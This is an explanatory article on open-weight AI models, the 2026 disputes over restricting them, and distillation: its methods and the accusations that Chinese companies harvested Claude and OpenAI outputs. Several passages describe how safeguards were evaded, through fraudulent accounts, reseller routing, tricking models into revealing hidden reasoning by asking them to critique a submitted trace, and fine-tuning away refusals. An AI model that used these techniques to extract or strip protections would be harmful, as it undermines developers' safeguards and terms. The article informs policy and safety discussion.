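# Restricting open-weight AI models, and the dispute over distillation and training data

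## Open weights, training data and how the two disputes met

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China and Meta in the United States have all published well-known open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to the model and gets answers. Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed.

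Two disputes surround these releases. The first is about safety. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so some researchers, companies and officials want limits on which models a developer may publish. The second is about copying, specifically whether a company may train its model on the answers of a competitor's model, or on text and images that belong to other people. The two disputes met in July 2026, when Moonshot announced an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American ones and the US government accused the company of copying one of them.

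### Weights and how training produces them

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a stretch of text, cut into short pieces that engineers call tokens, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. With $\theta$ standing for the weights, the output is

$$p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

Software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating until the answer is complete. The function's layout is fairly easy to describe, and many developers publish it. Finding good values for $\theta$ is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that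 spending for only the cost of the download.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers gather an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, filter it, and adjust the weights step by step so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. Formally, they minimise $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$ over the whole collection. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly but makes a poor assistant.

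Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It takes far less computing power than training the base model, but much more human labour. Developers train the model on worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They also reward it for outputs that human raters prefer or that a program confirms are correct, such as the solution to a maths problem (reinforcement learning). This teaches the model to follow instructions, write out its working before giving a final answer, and decline dangerous requests.

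The two stages also use different data, so the dispute over data has two parts. Pre-training uses mostly text written by people, many of whom never agreed to this use. Post-training increasingly uses synthetic data, which is text produced by other models. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is about distilling models that belong to someone else.

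### What an API customer gets and what a downloader gets

Outside software reaches a closed model through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that takes in text and returns text through a procedure hidden from the user, which may involve several models and various filters. It defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer that splits up the text, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the whole probability distribution for any input.

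If an API customer asks a model for the capital of Australia, they receive the word "Canberra". Someone with the weights can also see that the model gave, say, a 93% probability to Canberra and 4% to Sydney, trace the internal calculations that led there, and change the weights until the answer is always Sydney. The API customer also depends on the provider, which can log each request, alter the model overnight or close the account. The downloader has a fixed copy that works without anyone's permission, and can use it on confidential data without sending that data to another company.

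Downloading a model is easier than running it, though. Moonshot's largest model at the time of the July dispute, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they would fill about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more AI chips linked together. A small firm that wants to use K3 will therefore probably rent it through an API as well, from Moonshot or from another company that hosts the weights. Because the weights are open, no single company decides who may offer that service. The hardware requirement also matters to the safety dispute. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that misuse of the very largest open-weight models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. The Beijing-linked developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly.

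### Three meanings of "open"

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The term comes from software, where it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute a program's source code. For AI, the closest thing to an agreed standard is a definition from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the software definition. Under it, people must be free to use a system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also supply what a skilled person would need to build a substantially equivalent system. That means the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and detailed information about the training data, including where it came from, how the developer selected and processed it, and where others can get any of it that is available.

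The definition does not require developers to release all their training data. A hospital group could train a model on patient records, describe those records thoroughly, keep them private and still qualify. In a separate explanation, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the initiative lists "all legally shareable data" among the things a developer should release, which sounds stricter. Critics would go further and treat the data as the true source code, since the weights are derived from it statistically. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes that disagreement as unresolved. It also reports a worry about "open-washing", in which companies gain goodwill by calling a model open while withholding what outsiders would need to check or rebuild it.

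The weights, code and training data of a fully open model are available to everyone, with no restrictions on use. The table shows how open some familiar models are.

| Kind of release | What the public gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers, through an app or an API | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Open-weight | Weights and the code to run them, sometimes more | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 |
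| Data and code public, some uses forbidden | Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | BLOOM |
| Fully open | Weights, data and code, free for any use | OLMo |

The Open Source Initiative's category has no row of its own because the models that come closest to its definition, such as the OLMo family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, generally publish their data too. The international research collaboration that built BLOOM published everything, but the model's licence forbids certain uses, so it fails the first of the four freedoms. Meta's Llama models also have a restrictive licence, and Meta has not released their training code. DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its training methods, but not its training data. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot released K3's weights with a technical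 report and three pieces of training infrastructure, under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. That package would meet the definition only if it also included the complete training code and the full description of the data.

These distinctions matter less in the safety dispute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a person needs only the weights to repurpose a model. The missing data and code matter to scientists who want to reproduce a result and to anyone trying to establish what a developer trained on.

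### Two kinds of safeguard, and what is left of them after release

Some safeguards against misuse are part of a model's weights. In post-training, developers train the model to refuse requests for, say, instructions to make a nerve agent. Other safeguards run outside the model, on the provider's servers. Filters screen requests and answers, monitoring systems look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and staff ban accounts. For example, CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its protections.

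Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the safeguards on downloaded copies. Moonshot can filter and monitor traffic on its own API, but not on a copy that runs on someone else's machines. The refusals trained into the model are part of the weights, so a user who downloads it and asks for something dangerous will still encounter them. But that user can also train them away, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless fine-tuning for an ordinary business purpose can weaken them by accident.

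Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, test the model, show it to outside auditors, or decide against release. It can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese users put Meta's models to military uses that the licence prohibited. After release, a hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but this will stop few people other than casual users. Repairs are also slower, because the developer of an open model depends on users to install the new version, whereas the provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. A company that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it can't withdraw them once they are published, and much of the case for caution is based on this difference.

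### How the disputes joined in 2026

The accusations of copying came first. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of harvesting Claude's outputs through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The post connected the two disputes, arguing that a copied model would probably lack the original's safeguards and that publishing its weights would spread the danger further. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled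 people. The company warned that such abilities would soon spread and gave the model to selected companies for defensive work, a restriction it could impose only because it had kept control of the weights.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release its weights by the 27th. Moonshot said K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models it tested. Within days, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that the launch had revived efforts inside the US government to impose de facto bans on Chinese open models. Officials then separated the two issues, at least on paper. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), they endorsed open weights and ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of covertly copying Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.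 China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and added that companies in both countries practise distillation, according to a summary of its statement by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A joint British and American government evaluation published on 23 July rated K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of the day, so K3 looked less alarming than the reaction suggested, at least on Mythos-style hacking.

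The American industry answered on 24 July with an open letter published by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies behind it that day, among them Nvidia and Palantir; by 3 August there were more than 270, including Google and OpenAI. The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but urged Washington not to restrict them. They also defended distillation as a normal technique. The software developer Simon Willison found this the one surprise in the letter; his *Open letters about AI development* (2026) is a short chronology of that fortnight. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and asked instead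 for a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, tighter controls on chip exports to China, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

### Two questions that can have different answers

Two disputes underlie these events. The first is over whether governments or developers should restrict the release of powerful open-weight models. The second is over whether a developer may train on the outputs of other companies' models, or on other people's data, without their agreement.

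Whether to restrict open weights is a separate question from whether to restrict copying. A laboratory could train a model from scratch on text it had paid for, then publish weights that would substantially help someone planning a cyberattack. Another company could copy a rival's model through false accounts and keep the result on its own servers, without releasing any weights. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights but favours action on large-scale copying, and the White House position in July was mixed in much the same way. The letter's signatories wanted both open release and distillation left largely alone, with targeted legal remedies for unlawful extraction. One could also hold that learning from another model's answers is acceptable but that the most dangerous models should stay closed, however their developers trained them.

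Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a warning from advocates of open models that governments could end up restricting open-weight models generally, including those whose developers copied nothing, if they treat distillation as theft. Companies that sell closed models would gain from limits on free competitors, and David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, has accused them of seeking such limits.

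## What distillation is and what it is not

In distillation, a developer uses the output of one model, the teacher, to train another, the student. The developer computes a loss (a number that measures how wrong the student is) from that output and adjusts the student's weights to lower it. The output can be a list of probabilities, a text or a grade, and these differ a lot in how much information they carry and in who can obtain them.

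*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used "distillation" to mean compressing a large model, or a group of models whose predictions were averaged, into a small one that would be cheaper to run. A thesis from the same year, *Distilling Model Knowledge*, used the word more broadly, for any transfer of knowledge from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one. As the word is used today, the model that receives the knowledge, called the student, does not have to be small.

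### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model's next-token probabilities start as raw scores, called logits, which a function called the softmax converts. Hinton and colleagues put a temperature $T$ into that function:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $q_i$ is its probability. $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, giving unlikely tokens a larger share. Suppose a text begins "She poured the tea into a" and, for simplicity, that only three words could come next.

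| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| mug | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| shoe | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

If the training text continues with "cup", ordinary training shows only that "cup" was right. The teacher's probabilities also show that "mug" would have been reasonable and "shoe" strange, because the teacher assigns "mug" twenty times the probability of "shoe". Both probabilities are so small at $T=1$ that they have little effect on training, but raising $T$ to 3 makes them large enough to matter.

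The developer computes the student's probabilities $p_i$ at the same temperature and minimises

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i.$$

Two students can both give "cup" 95% at $T=1$ even if one has the same scores as the teacher and the other has the scores of "mug" and "shoe" swapped. Ordinary training on the word "cup" can't distinguish them, because both have a loss of $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.051. Against the teacher's softened probabilities, the matching student's loss is 0.832 and the other's is 0.987, so training pushes the second student towards the teacher's ranking. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) splits this loss into the entropy of the teacher's distribution (0.832 here), which training the student can't change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.155 for the second student), which measures how far the student's distribution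 is from the teacher's.

When the correct answers are also available, Hinton and colleagues recommend a weighted average of the two losses, which one can write as

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,T^2 L_{\text{soft}} + \alpha L_{\text{hard}},$$

where $L_{\text{hard}}$ is the ordinary loss at $T=1$ and $\alpha$ is small. The factor $T^2$ is there because raising the temperature shrinks the corrections from the soft part by roughly $1/T^2$. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

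Their experiment with handwritten digits illustrates how much information these probabilities can carry. A small network trained normally made 146 errors on the test images. The same network made 74 when it was also trained to match a larger network's softened probabilities, close to the larger network's own 67. They then removed every 3 from the images they used to train the small network. After they adjusted one number to correct its bias against answering "3", it missed only 14 of the 1,010 threes in the test. It had not trained on any 3s, but the larger network's probabilities had included how much each image of another digit resembled a 3.

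Unlike a digit recogniser, a language model builds on its own output. A student trained on existing text learns to continue text it didn't write, but in use it continues its own, including any mistakes. Small errors can then compound, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the text's length. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues therefore had the student write the text and the teacher supply its probabilities at each token. This method, called on-policy distillation, produced average gains 1.7 to 2.1 times as large as the usual methods did on summarising, translating and arithmetic, though the models were tiny by current standards.

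### Training on text and reasoning traces

A developer who sees only the teacher's words can still train on them. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, did this for machine translation. They trained a teacher, had it translate every sentence in the training set, and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. For a prompt $x$ and the teacher's answer $\hat{y}$, the student's training maximises

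$$\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}).$$

This is the same formula as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the only difference is that a model wrote the answers.

A single answer shows only a small part of what the teacher could have written. In Kim and Rush's experiments with German and English, the translation they kept had on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability, and the student still learned well from it. They also point out that if answers are sampled at random from the teacher, the average loss equals the loss against the teacher's whole distribution over answers. Text can therefore in principle convey the same information as the probabilities, but more slowly. In the tea example, a developer who can see the probabilities needs only one request, while a developer who sees only text has to ask repeatedly to learn that the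 teacher answers "cup" about 95 times in 100, "mug" about 5 times in 100, and "shoe" roughly once in 400.

A reasoning trace is the working a model writes out before its final answer. For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", the trace "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" shows a method, while the answer 408 alone helps little with the next multiplication. Training on traces uses the same kind of objective as training on answers alone. The developer maximises $\log p_\theta(r, \hat{y} \mid x)$, where $r$ is the trace, so the student is trained to reproduce each step of the working as well as the answer.

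Traces are therefore valuable to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) treats extracting traces as one of the most urgent forms of distillation. It describes people collecting prompts in bulk, together with the model's answers and traces. Many providers now hide the full trace, and the brief also describes a way around this, in which someone submits their own trace and asks the model to criticise and improve it. The corrections reveal something about how the model structures a solution.

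### The teacher as a grader

The teacher can also score the student's answers, in which case the student might never train on text the teacher wrote. The student generates several answers, the teacher scores each one or picks the better of two, and the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. If $s(x,y)$ is the teacher's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the aim is to maximise the student's average score, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[s(x,y)]$.

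A verdict carries little information, at most one bit for a choice between two answers and at most 3.3 bits for a mark from 1 to 10. But each verdict is about something the student did, so it corrects the student's own errors, which a fixed set of model answers may never cover. A developer can also ask a strong model to explain how it grades. The Frontier Model Forum describes people prompting for the model's criteria and how it finds mistakes, then using the explanation as training material.

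This is very different from what Hinton and colleagues meant by distillation, but it fits the definition because the teacher's outputs determine which way the student's weights move.

### Why an open-weight teacher gives more

| Form of distillation | With an API that returns only text | With the teacher's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities on existing text | No | Yes |
| Matching probabilities on the student's own text | No | Yes |
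| Training on the teacher's text | Yes | Yes |
| Training on reasoning traces | Only if the provider shows them | Yes |
| Using the teacher as a grader | Yes | Yes |

The methods in the first two rows need the teacher's probabilities. A provider could return these through its API, but most frontier models do not expose their logits, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *SODA* (2026) states that the standard on-policy distillation methods are useless on a model that returns only text. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can compute the probabilities for any text, including the student's failed attempts, and can also see the trace, because their own machine produces it. A developer can therefore distil an open-weight teacher more fully than a closed one.

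Matching probabilities is simplest when the teacher and student share a vocabulary, since otherwise their tokens don't line up. The developer also needs the hardware to run the teacher.

Researchers are also making text-only teachers more useful. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher and student each answer a prompt several times, and the student gets feedback on its answers based on the teacher's. Song and Zheng report that other methods train a separate model to tell the two sets of answers apart and use its judgments to reward the student. But these techniques don't recover the teacher's missing probabilities.

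### Theft of weights, scraping and ordinary use

A thief who copies a closed model's weights has the model itself, with all its abilities, and can use it without any training. A distiller ends up with a different model that gives similar answers but has its own weights and often a different architecture. Hinton and colleagues drew this distinction early on. They wrote that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, but that it can also be seen as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a second model can acquire without the values. Stealing weights usually requires breaking into a computer or bribing an insider, whereas a distiller can send the model questions.

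Web scraping is a way of collecting text, while distillation depends on what produced the text, so the two can overlap. A developer who scrapes a cookery forum for training data is collecting what people wrote, but one who scrapes a site where users post their ChatGPT conversations is also distilling, on the plain definition.

A programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug in her training code is using Claude as a tool, not distilling it. Claude's fix becomes part of her code, but she doesn't train her model to reproduce it. A team that has a GPT model grade its finished model and publishes the score is also using a tool. It would be distilling if it used those grades in training.

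### Authorised, unauthorised and adversarial

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Authorised distillation happens within one company, or under a permissive licence for an open-source model. The Forum says adversarial distillation often involves covert or indirect access to the teacher model's outputs, and often breaks the developer's terms of use or licence.

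The first definition does not fit a distillation service that OpenAI began selling in October 2024, described in its *Model Distillation in the API* (2024). Customers could store the answers that GPT-4o or o1-preview gave to their requests, filter them, and use them to fine-tune the cheaper GPT-4o mini, all on OpenAI's platform. The customers were outside companies and the teacher was a closed model, but OpenAI had authorised the distillation. The Forum acknowledges elsewhere in the brief that developers sometimes authorise distillation, so the definition is probably just loosely drafted. OpenAI has since begun to phase out the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

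The looseness of "adversarial" matters more. Each condition in the definition applies only "often", so neither is necessary, and the definition gives no firm way to decide disputed cases. The brief also calls the people involved "malicious actors", although it says that every method it lists has benign uses. "Malicious" seems a strange word for a start-up that quietly breaks a provider's terms to build a cheaper customer-service bot, even though doing so is wrong.

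"Unauthorised distillation" is a narrower term that does not require guessing at motives. It means distillation that breaks the teacher provider's terms or uses false identities to gain access. Both can be checked against the contract and account records, though whether the terms are enforceable is a separate legal question. The term does not cover distillation that was done without permission but broke no rule.

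### Cases near the boundary

When a company trains a small model on its flagship model's answers, the distillation is authorised on any definition, because the company controls both models and needs nobody else's permission. That authorisation covers only the use of the flagship's answers, not the data used to train the flagship. If the company trained the flagship on books whose authors objected, those authors have the same complaint, indirectly, about the small model.

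Training on the outputs of a permissively licensed model is nearly as clear. On 15 July 2026, the day before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the American company Thinking Machines released an open-weight model called Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that its developers had used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives more detail. The developers pre-trained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from those models. The fine-tuning took a small fraction of the computing power, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. The company wrote of "synthetic data", but the researcher Sebastian Raschka accurately calls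 the models that supplied it teachers. Thinking Machines could have obtained K2.5's full probabilities, but its account mentions only generated data, which an API customer could also have used.

Moonshot publishes K2.5 under a lightly modified MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. When Moonshot introduced this licence with Kimi K2 in July 2025, it added one condition, that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That condition does not forbid training on the outputs, so the distillation was authorised. It is unclear whether Inkling counts as a "derivative work" of K2.5. If it does, a very large product built on Inkling would have to credit Moonshot. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists synthetic data among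 the sources without naming Kimi, and gives Inkling's licence as Apache 2.0.

If K2.5 learned from the Claude answers that Anthropic accused Moonshot of harvesting, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Inkling through a licence that Anthropic never granted. Thinking Machines would still have broken no terms and used no false identity. The definition of unauthorised distillation applies to each transfer between models separately, as does the Frontier Model Forum's.

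Web text that already contains chatbot answers is harder to classify. People paste these answers into forums, product reviews and homework sites, and any developer who gathers a large part of the web collects them. Training on them is distillation by the plain definition, since the student trains on another model's outputs. But the developer may not know which passages came from a model, and may never have opened an account with the provider or agreed to its terms. If this counted as unauthorised distillation, nearly every developer that trains on recent web text would be guilty of it. A model that sometimes introduces itself as ChatGPT is also only weak evidence of covert distillation, because it could have learned the phrase from ordinary web text. A developer that searches the collected text for one rival's answers and trains heavily on them is distilling deliberately, though it may still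 not be breaking any agreement.

A developer might also buy logs of other people's chats. For example, an app company might pass its customers' questions to Claude, keep the answers and later sell the collection. A buyer that trains on the answers is clearly distilling, but whether it has authority to do so depends on what the seller was allowed to pass on, and the buyer may have deliberately avoided asking. If the seller's agreement with the provider forbade resale for training, the sale breached it, and a buyer who knew this can hardly claim to be innocent. If the agreement didn't address resale, the case is unclear. Both cases would seem to count as adversarial under the Forum's phrase "indirect access". The people who wrote the questions may have included medical or business details, so they could object even if the provider gave permission.

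The last case is a researcher who reads a few hundred of a model's solutions to algebra problems, notices how it breaks a problem into parts, and writes new exercises with her own worked answers. A student model trained on those exercises learns from her text, so this is not distillation, although the provider's terms might still restrict what she does with the original model's answers. The distinction depends on how much of the original model's wording and working remains in the training data. If she changes the numbers in each solution but keeps every step, or has a program paraphrase the solutions, the student is still training on the original model's output. If she writes only the questions and a program checks the student's answers, the training signal contains almost nothing from the original model.

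## What distillation has contributed to open-weight models

People who call Chinese open-weight models copies of American ones may mean that Chinese companies tried to harvest American models' outputs without permission, that training on those outputs improved the Chinese models, or that copying explains why open-weight models now trail the frontier by so little. There is plenty of evidence of attempts, though nearly all of it comes from the companies complaining about them. Experiments show that distillation can work very well. But nobody outside the accused companies knows how much it improved any particular model, so the claim that copying explains the small gap rests mostly on indirect arguments.

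### The accusations and the denials

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI told Congress in a February 2026 memo that DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically, and had disguised their requests by sending them through third parties. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, but didn't say who was behind it.

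Anthropic has published the most numbers. The table gives its counts of exchanges with Claude, each roughly one request and one reply. The February figures come from Anthropic's own post. The June figure comes from a letter to US senators and White House officials, as summarised in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The September figures come from two news accounts of a longer Anthropic report, Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

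| Company | February 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | – | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | – | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | no figure |
| Alibaba | – | nearly 29 million (April to June) | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | – | over 3.4 million (June to July) |
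| Xiaomi | – | – | over 400,000 (March to April) |
| SenseTime | – | – | no figure |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The difference could come from a later surge in exchanges, from attributing exchanges to Alibaba more broadly, or from both.

Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from IP addresses, request metadata, and shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the Alibaba traffic peaked at nearly 3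 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is around 850 a day per account, so the traffic looks automated.

A high volume of requests from false accounts is good evidence of unauthorised access, but weaker evidence of training. Anthropic says that the resellers who run these accounts mix distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Its September report also accuses Moonshot of passing almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot trained on those answers too, but Moonshot could have sold them without training on them. Infobae reports that Alibaba used Claude as a tool to build its internal training infrastructure, which is different from training on Claude's answers. According to unwire.hk, SenseTime bought logs of Claude conversations from a data supplier.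 Whether that counts as unauthorised distillation depends on what the supplier was allowed to sell.

OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts, starting in early July, to make its models reveal reasoning that it hides from users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI tied a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether all the operators were a single actor. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the attempts peaked at 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI conceded that they were "not necessarily successful". Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 and its test results before that peak, so those requests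 came too late to have contributed much, if anything, to K3.

The public evidence that Moonshot harvested Claude is much better than the evidence that it copied Claude Fable in particular. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on 22 July that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Fable while evading detection. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions only one case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, a distillation case that appears to have been Z.ai's. Infobae reports that Z.ai targeted Fable's hacking skills but found its defences too hard to get past, so it turned to the less advanced Opus 4.6. Most of the requests that Moonshot relayed also went to Opus. Anthropic's report describes only selected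 cases, so the government may know of others.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 through distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's accusation in September. Three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, had already issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to unwire.hk, the agencies also argued in the advisory that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training figure left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, called the American accusations groundless and a smear.

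### What outsiders can check

These attributions depend on account records that outsiders can't examine. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February post as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". That wording is accurate, because the company inferred the purpose from the pattern of requests. Fedasiuk favours sanctions, but he notes that the evidence so far has come from the accusers' own forensics. He wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or a similar body, to develop a way to verify such claims independently.

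However, anyone can test a released model. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes a study by researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk. They gave open-weight models 90 questions and the first few words of a closed model's reasoning, then compared the models' continuations. For some prompts, K3's continuations closely resembled the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Thinking Machines' Inkling did not reason like Claude Opus.

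The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". K3 might have come to resemble those models through ordinary web text, or through another model trained on their answers. Inkling had learned partly from Kimi K2.5, so its negative result means that if K2.5 had learned to reason like Claude, little of that style carried over. The negative result for DeepSeek doesn't rule out distillation, because a model trained only on Claude's final answers might not pick up its style of reasoning.

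Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made a stronger claim, quoted by Fedasiuk, that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. In the technical sense, a watermark is a pattern that a developer deliberately hides in a model's outputs. Finding one in another company's model would be much better evidence than a similar style of reasoning. Bessent may have been using the word loosely, and an outsider would need to see the pattern and the test for it before giving the claim much weight.

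### How much a student learns from its teacher

Copying looked disappointing in early experiments. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in the fine-tuning data. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more by building better base models than by imitating proprietary ones.

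In January 2025, DeepSeek had its R1 model write around 800,000 reasoning traces (worked solutions), filtered them for correctness and readability, and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them (TheSequence, 2026). These models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. They became far better at competition maths without any reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning.

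In its technical report on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same Qwen base model, which has 32 billion weights. The model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American maths contest after training on R1's solutions, but 47.0% after training directly with reinforcement learning. For a model of that size, and with that amount of reinforcement learning, imitating a strong teacher worked much better than trial and error. However, DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it had complete traces and could discard the bad ones, while a company using false accounts to distill another company's model usually sees less.

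OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, tests how much that missing reasoning matters. It focuses on hacking skill, because a student that learns from harmless coding help may also get better at attacks. Each training run began with the same pretrained student. One version learned from the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use, all of which a user normally sees. The other also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The training tasks covered programming and defensive cybersecurity.

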